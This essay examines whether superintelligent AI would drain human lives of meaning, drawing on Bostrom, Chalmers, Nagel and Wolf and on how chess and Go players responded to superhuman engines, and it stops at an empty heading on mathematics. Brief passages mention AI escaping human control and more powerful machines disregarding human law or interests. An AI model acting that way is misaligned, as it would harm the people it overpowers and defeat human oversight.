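# Would superintelligent AI make human life worthless?

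## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every field. Most warnings about it concern the harm it might do, such as escaping human control or killing people. A different objection is that human life would lose its worth even if a superintelligent machine did no harm. On this view, people would live among minds that do everything better than they do, or would become such minds themselves, and would lose the emotions and sense of purpose that make a human life worth having.

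Some people who raise this objection welcome human enhancement but want it to stop short of the superhuman. Enhancement means using medicine, genetics or computing to make people healthier, longer-lived or cleverer. Lichdar, a commenter on the forum LessWrong who once identified as a transhumanist, favours raising human intelligence by biological means and fears that leaving biology behind would end in a world without love or meaning. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "posthuman", "transhumanism" and above all "worthless" each have several meanings.

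### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If nobody halts the development of technology, machines or posthumans will surpass human beings in everything.
2. Human emotions, and the meaning of human lives, depend on something that being surpassed in everything would destroy.
3. Ordinary enhancement, such as better health or a better memory, does not destroy it.
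4. So people should welcome ordinary enhancement and stop before machines or posthumans surpass us in everything.

The conclusion does not follow from these three premises alone, because someone could accept them all and still think that a world without ageing or mental illness would be worth some loss of purpose. A defender also has to claim that what people would lose is worth more than what they would gain.

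The first premise includes an "if" because the conclusion is that people should stop, and that advice is useless if they cannot. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that they cannot, because every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country that bans it only hands the lead to someone else. If he is right, the argument may still describe a real loss, but it no longer supports any recommendation.

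The second premise doesn't specify the "something" that emotions and meaning depend on. People who find the argument persuasive have different things in mind, such as being good at things, being needed, or having a mortal body. To fit the third premise, the "something" must survive enhancements like a better memory or thirty more years of health, but be lost when machines overtake us. Meaning that depended simply on not being outdone would fail the first requirement, because most people already know somebody who outdoes them at whatever they do best, and ordinary enhancement would add to the number of such people.

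The third premise also requires a distinction between ordinary enhancement and radical enhancement, which raises human capacities far beyond what is now possible for any human. A short story by Bostrom about a person becoming posthuman roughly illustrates this distinction. At first the person grows healthier, sharper and more affectionate, but stays within the natural human range and can still share in human culture. By the age of 170, the person discusses thoughts and feelings that no unenhanced human could have. A defender of the third premise can accept the first stage and reject the second, but must then explain what is lost between the two.

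### Transhumanism, posthumans and superintelligence

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities. Bostrom (*In defense of posthuman dignity*, 2005) writes that transhumanists think enhancement technologies should be widely available, individuals should have broad discretion over which to use, and parents should normally have the right to choose enhancements for their future children. He places bioconservatives, who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature, at the other end of a scale he admits is crude.

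Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, also describes transhumanism as a movement whose ultimate goal is to become posthuman, and reports that its members use "transhuman" for a transitional human who is taking steps towards that goal. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, treats the desirability of becoming posthuman as a key premise of transhumanism. Someone who wants enhancement to stop short of the posthuman therefore fits neither side of this debate well. Such a person accepts much of what bioconservatives reject, but gives up the transhumanist goal and would limit individuals' freedom to choose enhancements.

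For "posthuman", Bostrom offers an exact definition. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, and a capacity is posthuman when it greatly exceeds the most that any current human could attain without new technology. Only what he calls general central capacities count, and he lists three:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as the appreciation of music, humour or mathematics;
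- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond with fitting feelings to situations and to other people.

One capacity is enough to make someone posthuman on this definition. A woman who stayed vigorous until the age of 200 would qualify, even if she had an average mind and half her neighbours could beat her at most things. Someone can therefore become posthuman without surpassing human beings in everything, which is what the first premise requires. A person who objects only to being surpassed in everything has no reason so far to object to this woman.

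The third item on the list, emotion, matters most for the argument because Bostrom treats it as something posthumans could have more of. In his usage, posthuman emotional capacity far exceeds what any present-day human could achieve unaided. He has in mind better-balanced versions of feelings we already know, and perhaps new ones that our brains cannot produce. He compares us to a child who cannot see why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. The cold calculators that some critics picture would therefore meet his standard for cognition but not for emotion.

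Bostrom's definition of "posthuman" does not imply a loss of emotion, so anyone who expects that loss has to give a reason for it. The definition does not refute the critics, though, because one capacity is enough to make a being posthuman, and a brilliant mind without any feelings would qualify. Bostrom claims only that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and he allows that others would be wretched.

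Porter instead defines a posthuman as a being that differs so radically from present humans in physical, cognitive and emotional capacities that it is no longer unambiguously human. He also applies the word to artificial beings, such as the robot "hosts" of the television series *Westworld*. The argument covers both machines and altered people, so it needs a similarly broad definition, in which a posthuman is any being, descended from or made by humans, whose basic capacities far exceed what any present human can reach. A superintelligent machine meets this definition through its cognition alone.

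Superintelligence concerns only intellect. The gap between it and human intellect could be enormous, and Porter cites Bostrom's suggestion that it would be more like the gap between a human and a beetle or a worm than the gap between a genius and an average person. But a system could outperform every human at every intellectual task and still feel nothing or have no body. "Surpass humans in everything" is therefore a stronger claim than "become superintelligent", unless "everything" means only what we can score as a performance. That clearly includes proving theorems, but it is less obvious that it includes being somebody's brother.

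### Two senses of posthumanism

The argument concerns "posthumanism" in the sense of aiming to move on to posthuman beings. In universities the word more often means a critique of humanism, the tradition that puts human beings at the centre of the world and treats them as a unique and superior form of life. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, complains that "posthuman" has become an umbrella term for both, and that this loose usage confuses experts and non-experts. Bostrom notes that the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles uses "posthuman" for a completely different concept from his own.

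The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a Vatican document on Christian anthropology, distinguishes the two. It describes transhumanism as a project that keeps human beings at the centre and seeks to perfect them, with the goal of overcoming ageing and even death. It reserves "posthumanism in the strict sense" for the critical view that there is no fixed human form worth preserving and that the boundary between human and machine is fluid. People can hold this view without wanting to build anything, and an engineer who wants to build superhuman successors may never have heard of it. The engineer's project would make the argument's first premise true if it succeeded. The critical view undercuts the second premise, because a person who doubts that there is a distinctive human form will also doubt that losing it would be a catastrophe.

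### Four meanings of "worthless"

The claim that superintelligence would make human lives worthless could mean that those lives would be

- of no use to others;
- of no meaning to the people who live them;
- bad to live;
- without moral status, so that nobody would owe those people anything.

Bostrom himself makes three of these distinctions. He separates how good a life is for the person living it from its effects on other people, and both from the person's moral status. A child who dies at fifteen of a painful illness, after years of poverty and isolation, has typically had a worse life than someone who enjoys eighty years of love and achievement, yet the two have equal moral status. Meaning needs a separate term because how meaningful a life is can differ from how pleasant it is. An exhausted and frightened nurse working through an epidemic may be living through both the most meaningful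 and the most miserable months of her life.

Suppose a retired surveyor has outlived her family and lives alone on her savings. She is teaching herself ancient Greek to read the *Iliad*, and every day she translates a page into a notebook she intends to burn. Better translations are already available. Suppose also that her life is of no use to anyone else. It still has meaning for her, because the work matters to her and gives her years a direction. It is also a good life to live, because she enjoys it. And she has full moral status, so a burglar who beat her up would wrong her as much as he would wrong a heart surgeon.

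The surveyor's contentment may depend on her forty years of useful work, so that someone who had never been useful could not feel it. But that is a claim about human psychology that needs evidence about people who have never been needed. It does not follow from the mere fact that a life is useless. This matters because uselessness is the kind of worthlessness that capable machines would most directly cause, while the argument requires at least the second kind, and much of its conclusion's force comes from the third and fourth.

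Moral status is the hardest of the four to lose. The International Theological Commission holds that human dignity is infinite and that people receive it as a gift rather than constructing or acquiring it. If that is right, no machine could diminish it by being more intelligent. Secular accounts that tie moral status to mental capacities protect it less. Porter discusses the philosopher Joseph Vukov's criterion that an individual is a person if it belongs to a natural kind whose normal members have some advanced cognitive capacity. This covers people with cognitive impairments, because normal members of their kind have the capacity. But Porter worries that beings as far above us as we are above beetles might set the standard for "advanced" too high for any human to meet.

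The worry that superintelligent AI would make human life worthless confuses how humans might be treated with the moral status they have. Superhuman beings might treat humans as if they had no moral status. That would be a disaster, but humans would still have that status, just as enslaved people did. The arrival of such beings would change what humans are owed only if "advanced" capacities meant capacities that are advanced compared with those of the cleverest minds around. It is hard to see why anyone should define the term that way, since a person's capacity to suffer, plan and understand stays the same when a greater mind arrives.

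### Where the idea came from, and how far AI has come

The first premise goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good did not see this as a loss, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

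History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the concept to Good's 1965 paper. Vinge traces the word "singularity" further back, to a conversation Stanislaw Ulam had with John von Neumann, though he thinks von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge uses the word to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which our models of the future stop working. He named four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first relies on AI alone, which is one reason the argument covers posthumans as well as machines.

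Vinge was also gloomier than Good about the consequences. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. He wrote that physical extinction was possible but might not be the scariest outcome. He imagined minds of human ability running as components inside larger systems, with a single-minded dedication that we would now regard as a mental illness. Even in the best outcome, he saw a problem with living forever. A mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, while a mind that did grow might feel no kinship with the person it had once been. This is a problem for anyone who wants a very long life without becoming superhuman, since on Vinge's view such a life requires growth.

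The first premise is still a forecast. Good believed it more likely than not that the machine would exist before 2000. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still a few years away. Machines already beat the best human players at chess and Go, and AI has matched or passed people in a growing list of other intellectual tasks, but no system yet does so in virtually every field.

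### Three routes to worthlessness

There are three main ways to fill the blank in the second premise.

The comparison route is the claim that human lives lose worth because machines are better at everything. On this account, being surpassed destroys the standing that comes from doing something well. The route supports the second premise, mainly the half about meaning. It also depends on the first premise in its strongest form, because if humans stayed ahead in even one field, some of them could keep that standing.

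According to the redundancy route, lives lose worth because nothing needs a human to do it. This route also supports the second premise, with being needed as the thing AI would destroy, but the technology can be much less capable. A machine that does a job slightly worse than a person, at a hundredth of the cost, can make the person redundant without surpassing anyone. Stopping short of superintelligence might therefore not prevent this loss, and a defender who relies on redundancy may have to set the limit on AI development earlier than the argument's conclusion does.

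The replacement route is the claim that worth is lost because the beings who inherit the future lack human emotions or values. It supports the half of the second premise that concerns emotions, and it is the only one of the three routes that also directly supports the third premise. If love and grief depend on a certain kind of body and upbringing, a person with a better memory still has that body and upbringing, but a digital mind may not. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a more gradual version. It lists features that human societies share, including empathy, family, jokes and mourning, and warns that technology will make it ever easier and more tempting to overcome the constraints in our surroundings, bodies and minds. In this version, no sharp line separates safe enhancement from dangerous enhancement, so the third premise loses the support it would get from a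 line between biological and non-biological minds.

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. The Gray Area, a Vox podcast, devoted an episode to it and described it as a growing movement. A successionist can argue that nothing of worth need disappear with humanity if the AIs that replace us have feelings and values of their own.

The routes also differ in whom they affect. Comparison and redundancy threaten people who remain human alongside the machines. Replacement concerns what the future contains, and it could happen even if everyone now alive had a long and happy life. Existing defences of posthumanity do not address all of these routes. Bostrom sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels: that it cannot be done, that it would be too difficult or costly, that it would be bad for society, that posthuman lives would be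 worse than human ones, and that even good posthuman lives would not benefit us. He answers only the last two, which cover replacement. The concern that people who stay human would feel outclassed or unneeded fits best under the third, which he expressly sets aside.

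## Chalmers's four futures: does being surpassed make a life matter less?

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, asked in *The Singularity* (2010) what would become of people in a world with far more intelligent machines. He wrote that living there as inferiors "threatens to greatly diminish the significance of our lives". He gave no argument for this claim, which many readers will find obvious. "Significance" can mean several things, and only some kinds of significance are reduced when somebody better comes along.

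Chalmers uses "AI+" to mean artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour to avoid disputes about machine minds.

### Extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration

Chalmers sees four possible places for humans once AI+ or AI++ exists. He briefly dismisses extinction as obviously undesirable from a self-interested standpoint. Earlier in the paper, he distinguishes this standpoint, which considers how good a world would be for a person and those they care about, from a neutral one. He thinks it would plausibly be bad in the self-interested sense if nonhuman systems replaced humans altogether. But he allows that there is a case for calling it good in the neutral sense, at least for someone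 who ties the value of lives to their intelligence and complexity.

Under isolation, humans survive but have little or no contact with the machines. The machines, the humans, or both might live in a virtual world of their own. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this, and compares it to a culture that cuts itself off and blinds itself to progress elsewhere. That gives curious people a reason to avoid isolation, but it has little to do with whether an isolated life would be meaningful. Monks in a closed order also miss most of what the outside world achieves, and many entered in search of meaning.

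Under inferiority, humans and machines share a world and deal with each other, and the humans are the lesser party. Chalmers objects that this arrangement might not work in practice, because the machines would almost certainly run so much faster than we do. He also objects to the loss of significance. He concedes that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued our happiness above everything else, but even then he would much prefer to be their peer. So his complaint cannot just be that inferiors would suffer.

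That leaves integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves. People could do this by enhancing their brains, or by copying a brain into a computer (uploading) and then enhancing the copy. Chalmers thinks that anyone who wants to match the machines in the long run will probably have to give up the biological brain entirely. But an upload might not be conscious, or it might be conscious but be somebody else. Chalmers says that a life without consciousness would have "greatly diminished meaning and value", which is close to what he says about inferiority. He leans towards the view that consciousness depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, in which case an upload could be conscious, but he admits that there is no orthodox theory of which systems are conscious.

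People who want enhancement to stop short of the superhuman often share Chalmers's dislike of inferiority, yet he recommends integrating with the machines, the step they most want to avoid. If being outclassed is the only problem, enhancing ourselves to keep up with the machines solves it as well as halting them would, and is the better plan if nobody can halt them. The comparison route therefore gives no reason to stop on its own. Someone who prefers to halt has to add that integration would itself destroy something, such as human love, and that argument belongs to the replacement route because it is about what posthuman beings would be like.

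### From "surpassed" to "less significant"

Chalmers's half-sentence needs at least one more premise. A defender might fill it out like this:

1. Under inferiority, machines do everything that humans do, and do it better.
2. The significance of a person's life depends on how what she does compares with what others do.
3. So a human life under inferiority has less significance than the same life would have now.

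*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) phrases the same step as a question. If machines produce better science, music and art than we do, "what role is there left for us to play?" The paper presents this as part of a temptation to hand over leadership to AI. The question assumes that people must be the best to have a role, but most roles in life, such as goalkeeper or grandmother, are filled by people who are nowhere near the best in the world.

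The second premise is the doubtful one, and whether it is true depends on what "significance" means. It could mean a person's rank, her share of everything achieved, or the quality of what she does and feels, regardless of what others do.

Suppose a botanist spends forty years working out which mosses grow in her county, and we could score this at 10 units of achievement in a world whose total is 1,000. Machines then add 999,000 units. The last column of the table shows the result under integration, if every human became a thousand times as productive and the total came to the same million.

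| | Before the machines | Inferiority | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her achievement | 10 | 10 | 10,000 |
| World total | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Her share | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |

Her share falls a thousandfold under inferiority, but her achievement doesn't change. She identified the same mosses, and the wet mornings when she found them were just as enjoyable.

Share is a poor measure of significance. If an arsonist burned 900 of the original 1,000 units, all of them other people's work, the botanist's share would rise from 1% to 10%, but nobody would say the fire had made her life more significant. Shares also add up to 100%, so if significance were a share, every gain for one person would be a loss for someone else, and universal literacy or the end of smallpox could not have made human lives more significant overall.

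Rank has similar faults. She would move up if every better botanist died, and she would drop a million places if a company ran a million copies of one superior botany program, even though every copy knows the same things. Isolation cannot improve her rank among everyone who exists, because the machines still exist. But if only her rank among those she deals with counts, isolation restores it completely, and Chalmers would have had a reason to favour isolation, which he rejects.

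On the absolute reading, where significance is the quality of what a person does and feels, the second premise is false and the conclusion does not follow. Chalmers's own remarks suggest this, since he writes that conscious experiences are a central part of what gives our lives meaning and value. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine could be as far above us as we are above mice without having richer experiences than ours, or any experiences at all. Even if its experiences were richer, they would not make the botanist's any worse.

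A defender can fairly object that the example assumes the 10 units stay fixed. If a machine publishes a complete survey of the county's mosses a week before she publishes hers, her work adds almost nothing to what is known, and on one way of counting, her achievement falls from 10 to nearly zero. That loss is real, but it comes through the redundancy route rather than from being surpassed, since a survey slightly worse than hers would have caused almost the same loss.

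Her experience could also change. Chalmers suggests that an intelligence explosion could be bad for people because certain intellectual pursuits would come to *seem* pointless. If the botanist becomes discouraged and stays at home, both her activities and her feelings get worse. The history of chess and Go offers some evidence on whether people do become discouraged when machines beat them.

Integration raises the botanist's achievement to 10,000, but it only returns her share to the 1% she started with. Her rank among humans does not change if everyone improves by the same factor. In a world of eight billion superintelligences, almost all of them would still be worse than somebody else at whatever they did. So integration only restores what a person who cares about rank or share had before. The better argument for it is that she could understand and do a thousand times more, which would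 be just as strong a reason if no machine had ever outdone her.

### Almost everyone is outclassed already

Most people are already outdone at whatever they do best. If only the best led significant lives, superintelligence could therefore take significance away only from a few champions. Someone might reply that a respectable position in the middle is enough, but a person in the middle already has billions of people above her and does not usually find her life pointless.

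Most people care more about local comparisons, such as being the best baker in the village or the funny one in the family. This kind of standing has survived much stronger competition from outside. When television brought the world's best comedians into people's homes, an uncle could still be the funny one in the family, because nobody compared him with the comedians on television. Machines would threaten local standing only if people began to compare themselves with machines.

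But a superintelligence that surpassed humans in everything would be a single being that was better than the botanist at everything she does. Today, somebody is better than she is at each of those things, but it is a different person each time. A better botanist may be a worse cook, and doesn't know her daughter as well as she does. We can rarely rank two whole people, since each is usually better at something, and this lets most of us avoid the thought that someone is simply better than we are. With such a machine around, the botanist could no longer point to something she does better.

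This discovery would be painful for some people, and the best case for Chalmers's claim probably starts with that pain. But the botanist seems to lose only a consolation, because the value of her work, her marriage and her knowledge of mosses never depended on the better botanist being a bad cook.

The size of the gap also matters because it affects whether we can learn from those who surpass us. A weak violinist can usually learn from a strong one, but a mouse cannot learn algebra from us. *The human biological advantage over AI* opens its discussion with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that technical progress will become too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. If he is right, people could live in a world whose most important events they cannot understand, even when someone explains them. That would be a loss on the absolute reading too, since understanding the world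 is part of what many people live for. But the loss is one of understanding, and it would be smaller if the machines were good teachers.

People also take pride in what humanity does. Someone who has never been near a rocket may still feel that "we" went to the Moon. If machines made all the great discoveries, people might feel less of this pride, depending on who they count as "we". Replying to his critics in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) suggests that "our superintelligent descendants" may be the best hope for progress on the problem of consciousness, even if it is too hard for humans. He has spent much of his career on that problem, yet he writes with hope about being overtaken on it, and he seems to care more about getting the answer than about a human finding it.

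"Inferior" can also describe someone's position in society rather than her abilities. A servant whose employer can dismiss him on a whim is in an inferior position even if he is the cleverer of the two, while a mathematician's slower colleague may have the same rights and vote as she does. When Chalmers says he would prefer to be the machines' peer, part of the appeal may be that he would not be at anyone's mercy. That is a strong reason to worry about inferiority, but the worry is about power rather than intelligence. Good laws or well-designed machines might protect people who are far less intelligent, and an upload would still be vulnerable, however intelligent it was, if somebody else could switch it off.

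### Meaning without comparison

Philosophers who write about meaning in life rarely make it depend on being better than others. Thaddeus Metz reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* that many of them treat "importance" and "significance" as synonyms of "meaningfulness", while some distinguish significance from meaningfulness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* lists three senses of "meaning": making sense of things, purpose, and significance. A botanist who could not follow what the machines were doing might make less sense of things but keep both purpose and significance.

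Susan Wolf writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, on her own view, meaning arises from "active and subjectively fulfilling engagement in projects of objective worth" (Wolf (1998), in *Life, meaning of*). A person has to be absorbed in what she does, and it has to be worth doing. Someone who loves counting the tiles on his bathroom wall meets only the first condition, and a doctor who does good work but is bored by it meets only the second. Neither condition is about how well anyone else does the same thing. A superior machine could therefore reduce the meaning of the botanist's life, in Wolf's sense, only by spoiling her absorption or by making the project no longer worth doing.

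In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, Metz describes accounts of meaning as accounts of which "highly ranked purposes" a person ought to realise to make her life matter. He is ranking purposes rather than the people who pursue them. Raising a child may rank above collecting bottle tops, and it would still do so if a machine were the best parent in the world. In an earlier edition of the entry, Metz also distinguishes meaning from moral status, so even if Chalmers were right about significance, it would not follow that anyone owed humans less.

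A philosopher could make meaning depend on comparison, for instance by counting a purpose only if the person achieves it better than nearly everyone else. Such a theory would support Chalmers's claim, but it would also imply that most lives so far have had little meaning. A person who thinks that meaning depends entirely on her own attitudes may also find that her life loses its meaning when a machine outdoes her, if she cared about being outstanding. The loss would be real for her, but a neighbour who cares about something else would not suffer it.

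Thomas Nagel's essay *The Absurd* (1971) addresses a similar worry about scale. People sometimes call our lives absurd because we are tiny and short-lived, and because nothing we do will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing about that distant time matters now, including the fact that what we do won't matter then. He also asks why our lives, if they are absurd at our present size, would be any less absurd if we filled the universe.

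Nagel locates the absurdity in a clash within each of us. We take our lives seriously, yet we can step back and see that we have no final justification for doing so. A mouse escapes this only because it cannot step back. A superintelligence that took its own projects seriously could presumably step back at least as far as we can, and would find no final justification either. If so, becoming superintelligent would not free the botanist from absurdity, and living beside a superintelligence would not make her more absurd. Someone could agree with all of this and still think that small achievements matter less than large ones, but the botanist's achievement is no smaller than it was before.

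Some writers on future generations had made a similar claim, that our lives would be empty and pointless if humanity had no future. Trisel (2004) calls this greatly exaggerated. If he is right, even extinction would not take away the meaning of lives already lived, which makes it harder to believe that the existence of a more intelligent AI could.

### Should we care about our doom?

Chalmers's paper drew 26 responses in a journal symposium. In one of them, *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz (2012) argues that Chalmers proves too much. If an intelligence explosion is as likely as Chalmers says, Prinz reasons, it has probably happened already, and we are probably simulated beings created by a superintelligence. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we became clever enough to threaten them. Prinz also thinks we may destroy ourselves through disease, weapons or damage to the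 environment. He concludes that we are doomed either way and that perhaps we should not care.

Chalmers finds the simulation argument interesting but doubts it leads to doom. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulated universes at once and collect the statistics at the end, much as scientists leave a program running overnight. An unwatched simulation poses little danger to its creators, so they would have little reason to shut it down early.

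As for not caring, Chalmers says that Prinz appears to hold a version of the view that no deep fact makes someone the same person from one day to the next. On this view, special concern for one's own future is irrational, or at least not a matter of reason. Blackmore cheerfully defends the view in *She won't be me*. She thinks the "me" of this moment will soon be gone for good, and finds this liberating. But she still thinks the future matters, because what she does now will make many future selves happier or unhappier, and wiser or less wise.

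Chalmers has some sympathy for the view, although he can't stop caring about his own future. The view would change how we should think about two of his options. Extinction could still be bad because it prevents many good lives, but not because it deprives people alive now of later years. Integration would be less frightening, because even if an upload would be somebody else, so would tomorrow's biological self. The view has no bearing on inferiority, because if being outclassed makes a life less significant, it does so today, whether or not the same person exists tomorrow.

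Chalmers's 2012 reply considers whether humans could bargain with machines, but does not return to the four options or the claim about significance. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that conflict between humans and machines would resemble conflict between an old generation and a young one, and that familiar tools such as legal contracts could manage it. Chalmers doubts that humans would have enough to offer far more powerful systems, or that such systems would have much incentive to respect human law. Everything would depend on the machines' values, and even values similar to ours might not be enough, as the history of indigenous peoples and the societies that invaded them suggests. This is a more serious objection to inferiority than the one about significance, because it concerns what the stronger party could do to the weaker one.

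### Worth to a machine and worth to oneself

A superintelligence might have power over us, so what it thinks of us could matter. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes that a sentient artificial superintelligence (ASI) might judge humanity by how morally we behave, how much we helped to create it, and whether we have anything of value in ourselves. He also drafts a scorecard for the help we gave, on which humanity gets its highest mark for financial investment.

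Van Belle then asks what our "uniquely human value proposition" would be. He thinks a far more intelligent being would not be impressed by our reasoning or science, and might be able to produce better art and philosophy too. But it might envy our capacity to love, laugh or enjoy a sunset, if it could not fully reproduce experiences that depend on having a body. He concludes that becoming better versions of ourselves would improve our lives and make us more valuable to the machines.

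He mistakenly treats these two kinds of value as one. He writes that thinking from the machine's perspective forces us to re-examine what it means to be human, because qualities we took to be "of value, of interest and essential to our wellbeing", such as reasoning and planning, may become far less important. These qualities may well become less interesting to a superintelligence, but it doesn't follow that they become less essential to our wellbeing. A woman who enjoys working out a proof for herself gets the same enjoyment whether or not the proof is trivial for a machine.

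The two kinds of value can differ widely. Van Belle observes in a footnote that some humans value pigs mainly for how they taste, and rhinoceroses for their horns. A large horn makes a rhinoceros worth more to a poacher, but it doesn't make the animal's life better for the animal, and if anything shortens it. In the same way, a superintelligence might prize some feature of ours that we barely notice, or have no interest in what matters most to us.

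What a superintelligence thinks of us would still matter in practice, because it might determine whether we keep our land, our freedom or our lives. Contempt can also hurt by itself, and people living among beings that despised them might be miserable. So we have good reason to hope that the machines think well of us, or that their designers make them kind. But their opinion would not settle what our lives are worth to us. The botanist could still have a meaningful life if every machine on Earth rated her at zero, as long as she could keep studying mosses.

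## Chess, Go and mathematics after machines became better

If being outclassed made what people do insignificant, we would expect them to become discouraged in fields where machines have already overtaken the best humans. Computers have been stronger than any human at chess for about twenty years and at Go for about ten, and in 2026 they began to solve famous problems in mathematics. How people in these fields responded can show whether they became discouraged, which would be a real loss even if significance depends only on what a person does and feels. But it can't prove that their lives kept their significance, since someone can cheerfully keep doing something pointless.

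### Chess since Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. Six games were weak evidence that machines had passed humans, though people usually date the change to that match. Vladimir Kramnik, who had since taken Kasparov's title, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, and after that few people doubted that machines were stronger. In later exhibition matches, the human usually started with an advantage, such as an extra pawn.

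The size of the gap today can be estimated from Elo ratings, which predict how many points a player will score. If the weaker player is D rating points behind, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The highest chess rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The best engines are rated roughly 3,600 on lists that enthusiasts keep, about 700 points higher. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 0.017 points a game. At his peak, Carlsen could have expected one draw in about 29 games against these engines, and no wins.

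That figure is approximate, because an Elo rating only measures a player against others in the same pool. The engines on these lists play each other, while Carlsen earned his rating against people. Nobody has aligned the two scales, so the true gap could easily be 500 points or 900.

Even so, the gap is not unusual in ordinary chess. A club player rated 1,500 is 1,300 points behind a champion rated 2,800, and by the same formula should expect to score about 0.0006 points a game. Long before engines were any good, such players were further behind the human champion than the champion now is behind the engines, and they kept playing.

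More people seem to play chess now than before engines became better than humans. The website Chess.com announced 100 million members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though these are accounts rather than people, and many are surely dormant. Netflix said that 62 million households watched *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional chess prodigy, in its first four weeks in 2020. These numbers show that people still play chess and take an interest in it, but not that engines made it more attractive. The series, the pandemic lockdowns and cheap internet access probably explain much of the growth.

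Prize money for the world chess championship, however, has fallen even before adjusting for inflation. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, and Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024. It would be hard to attribute the fall to chess engines, because rival organisations split the world title between 1993 and 2006, and some money has moved to other events, such as the $1.5 million chess tournament at the 2025 Esports World Cup in Riyadh.

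Players train with engines, and broadcasts show the engine's evaluation beside the board, so spectators often know that the champion has blundered before the champion does. Organisers ban engines during play and search players for phones. Engines would improve the moves, so the ban makes sense only if people value more in chess than the quality of the moves. Fans also want to see which of two people will find the right move with a clock running.

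### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

Go has far more possible positions than chess, and programs played it badly until the 2010s, so Go players could feel safe for longer. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee, who had won 18 international titles, won only the fourth game. In May 2017, a newer version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

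Lee retired in November 2019, at 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had retired because he could no longer enjoy the game after losing to AlphaGo. His case is the best evidence for the comparison route, because he still had his income, his opponents and his audience after the loss.

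Lee had other reasons to retire. Most top Go players peak in their twenties, and he was in a long dispute with the Korean Go association. But his own explanation deserves to be believed, and it partly fits the prediction that superior machines would hurt a few champions who cared above all about being the best. The fit is only partial because he also complained to *The New York Times* that much of people's awe at creativity and originality had disappeared since AI arrived. That loss would also affect players who never expected to be number one but loved making moves that nobody had thought possible.

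Ke Jie wept during his match but went on competing. Most other professionals also kept competing, and their play improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. The smaller the shortfall, the better the human decision. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for decades and then rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared.

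They also checked each game for moves that departed from all earlier recorded games. These novel moves became more common after AlphaGo and more strongly associated with good decisions. Players had performed at roughly the same level for sixty years before they began to play better and more inventively, which suggests that AlphaGo did not discourage them.

The design has weak points. Because a program set the standard, a professional could score well by memorising the moves it rates highest, without understanding them, and players may have learned some of the "novel" moves from a computer at home. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI. The data also contain only the moves of people who kept playing, and because Lee's games stop in 2019, his unhappiness cannot lower the average.

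### Mathematics in 2026

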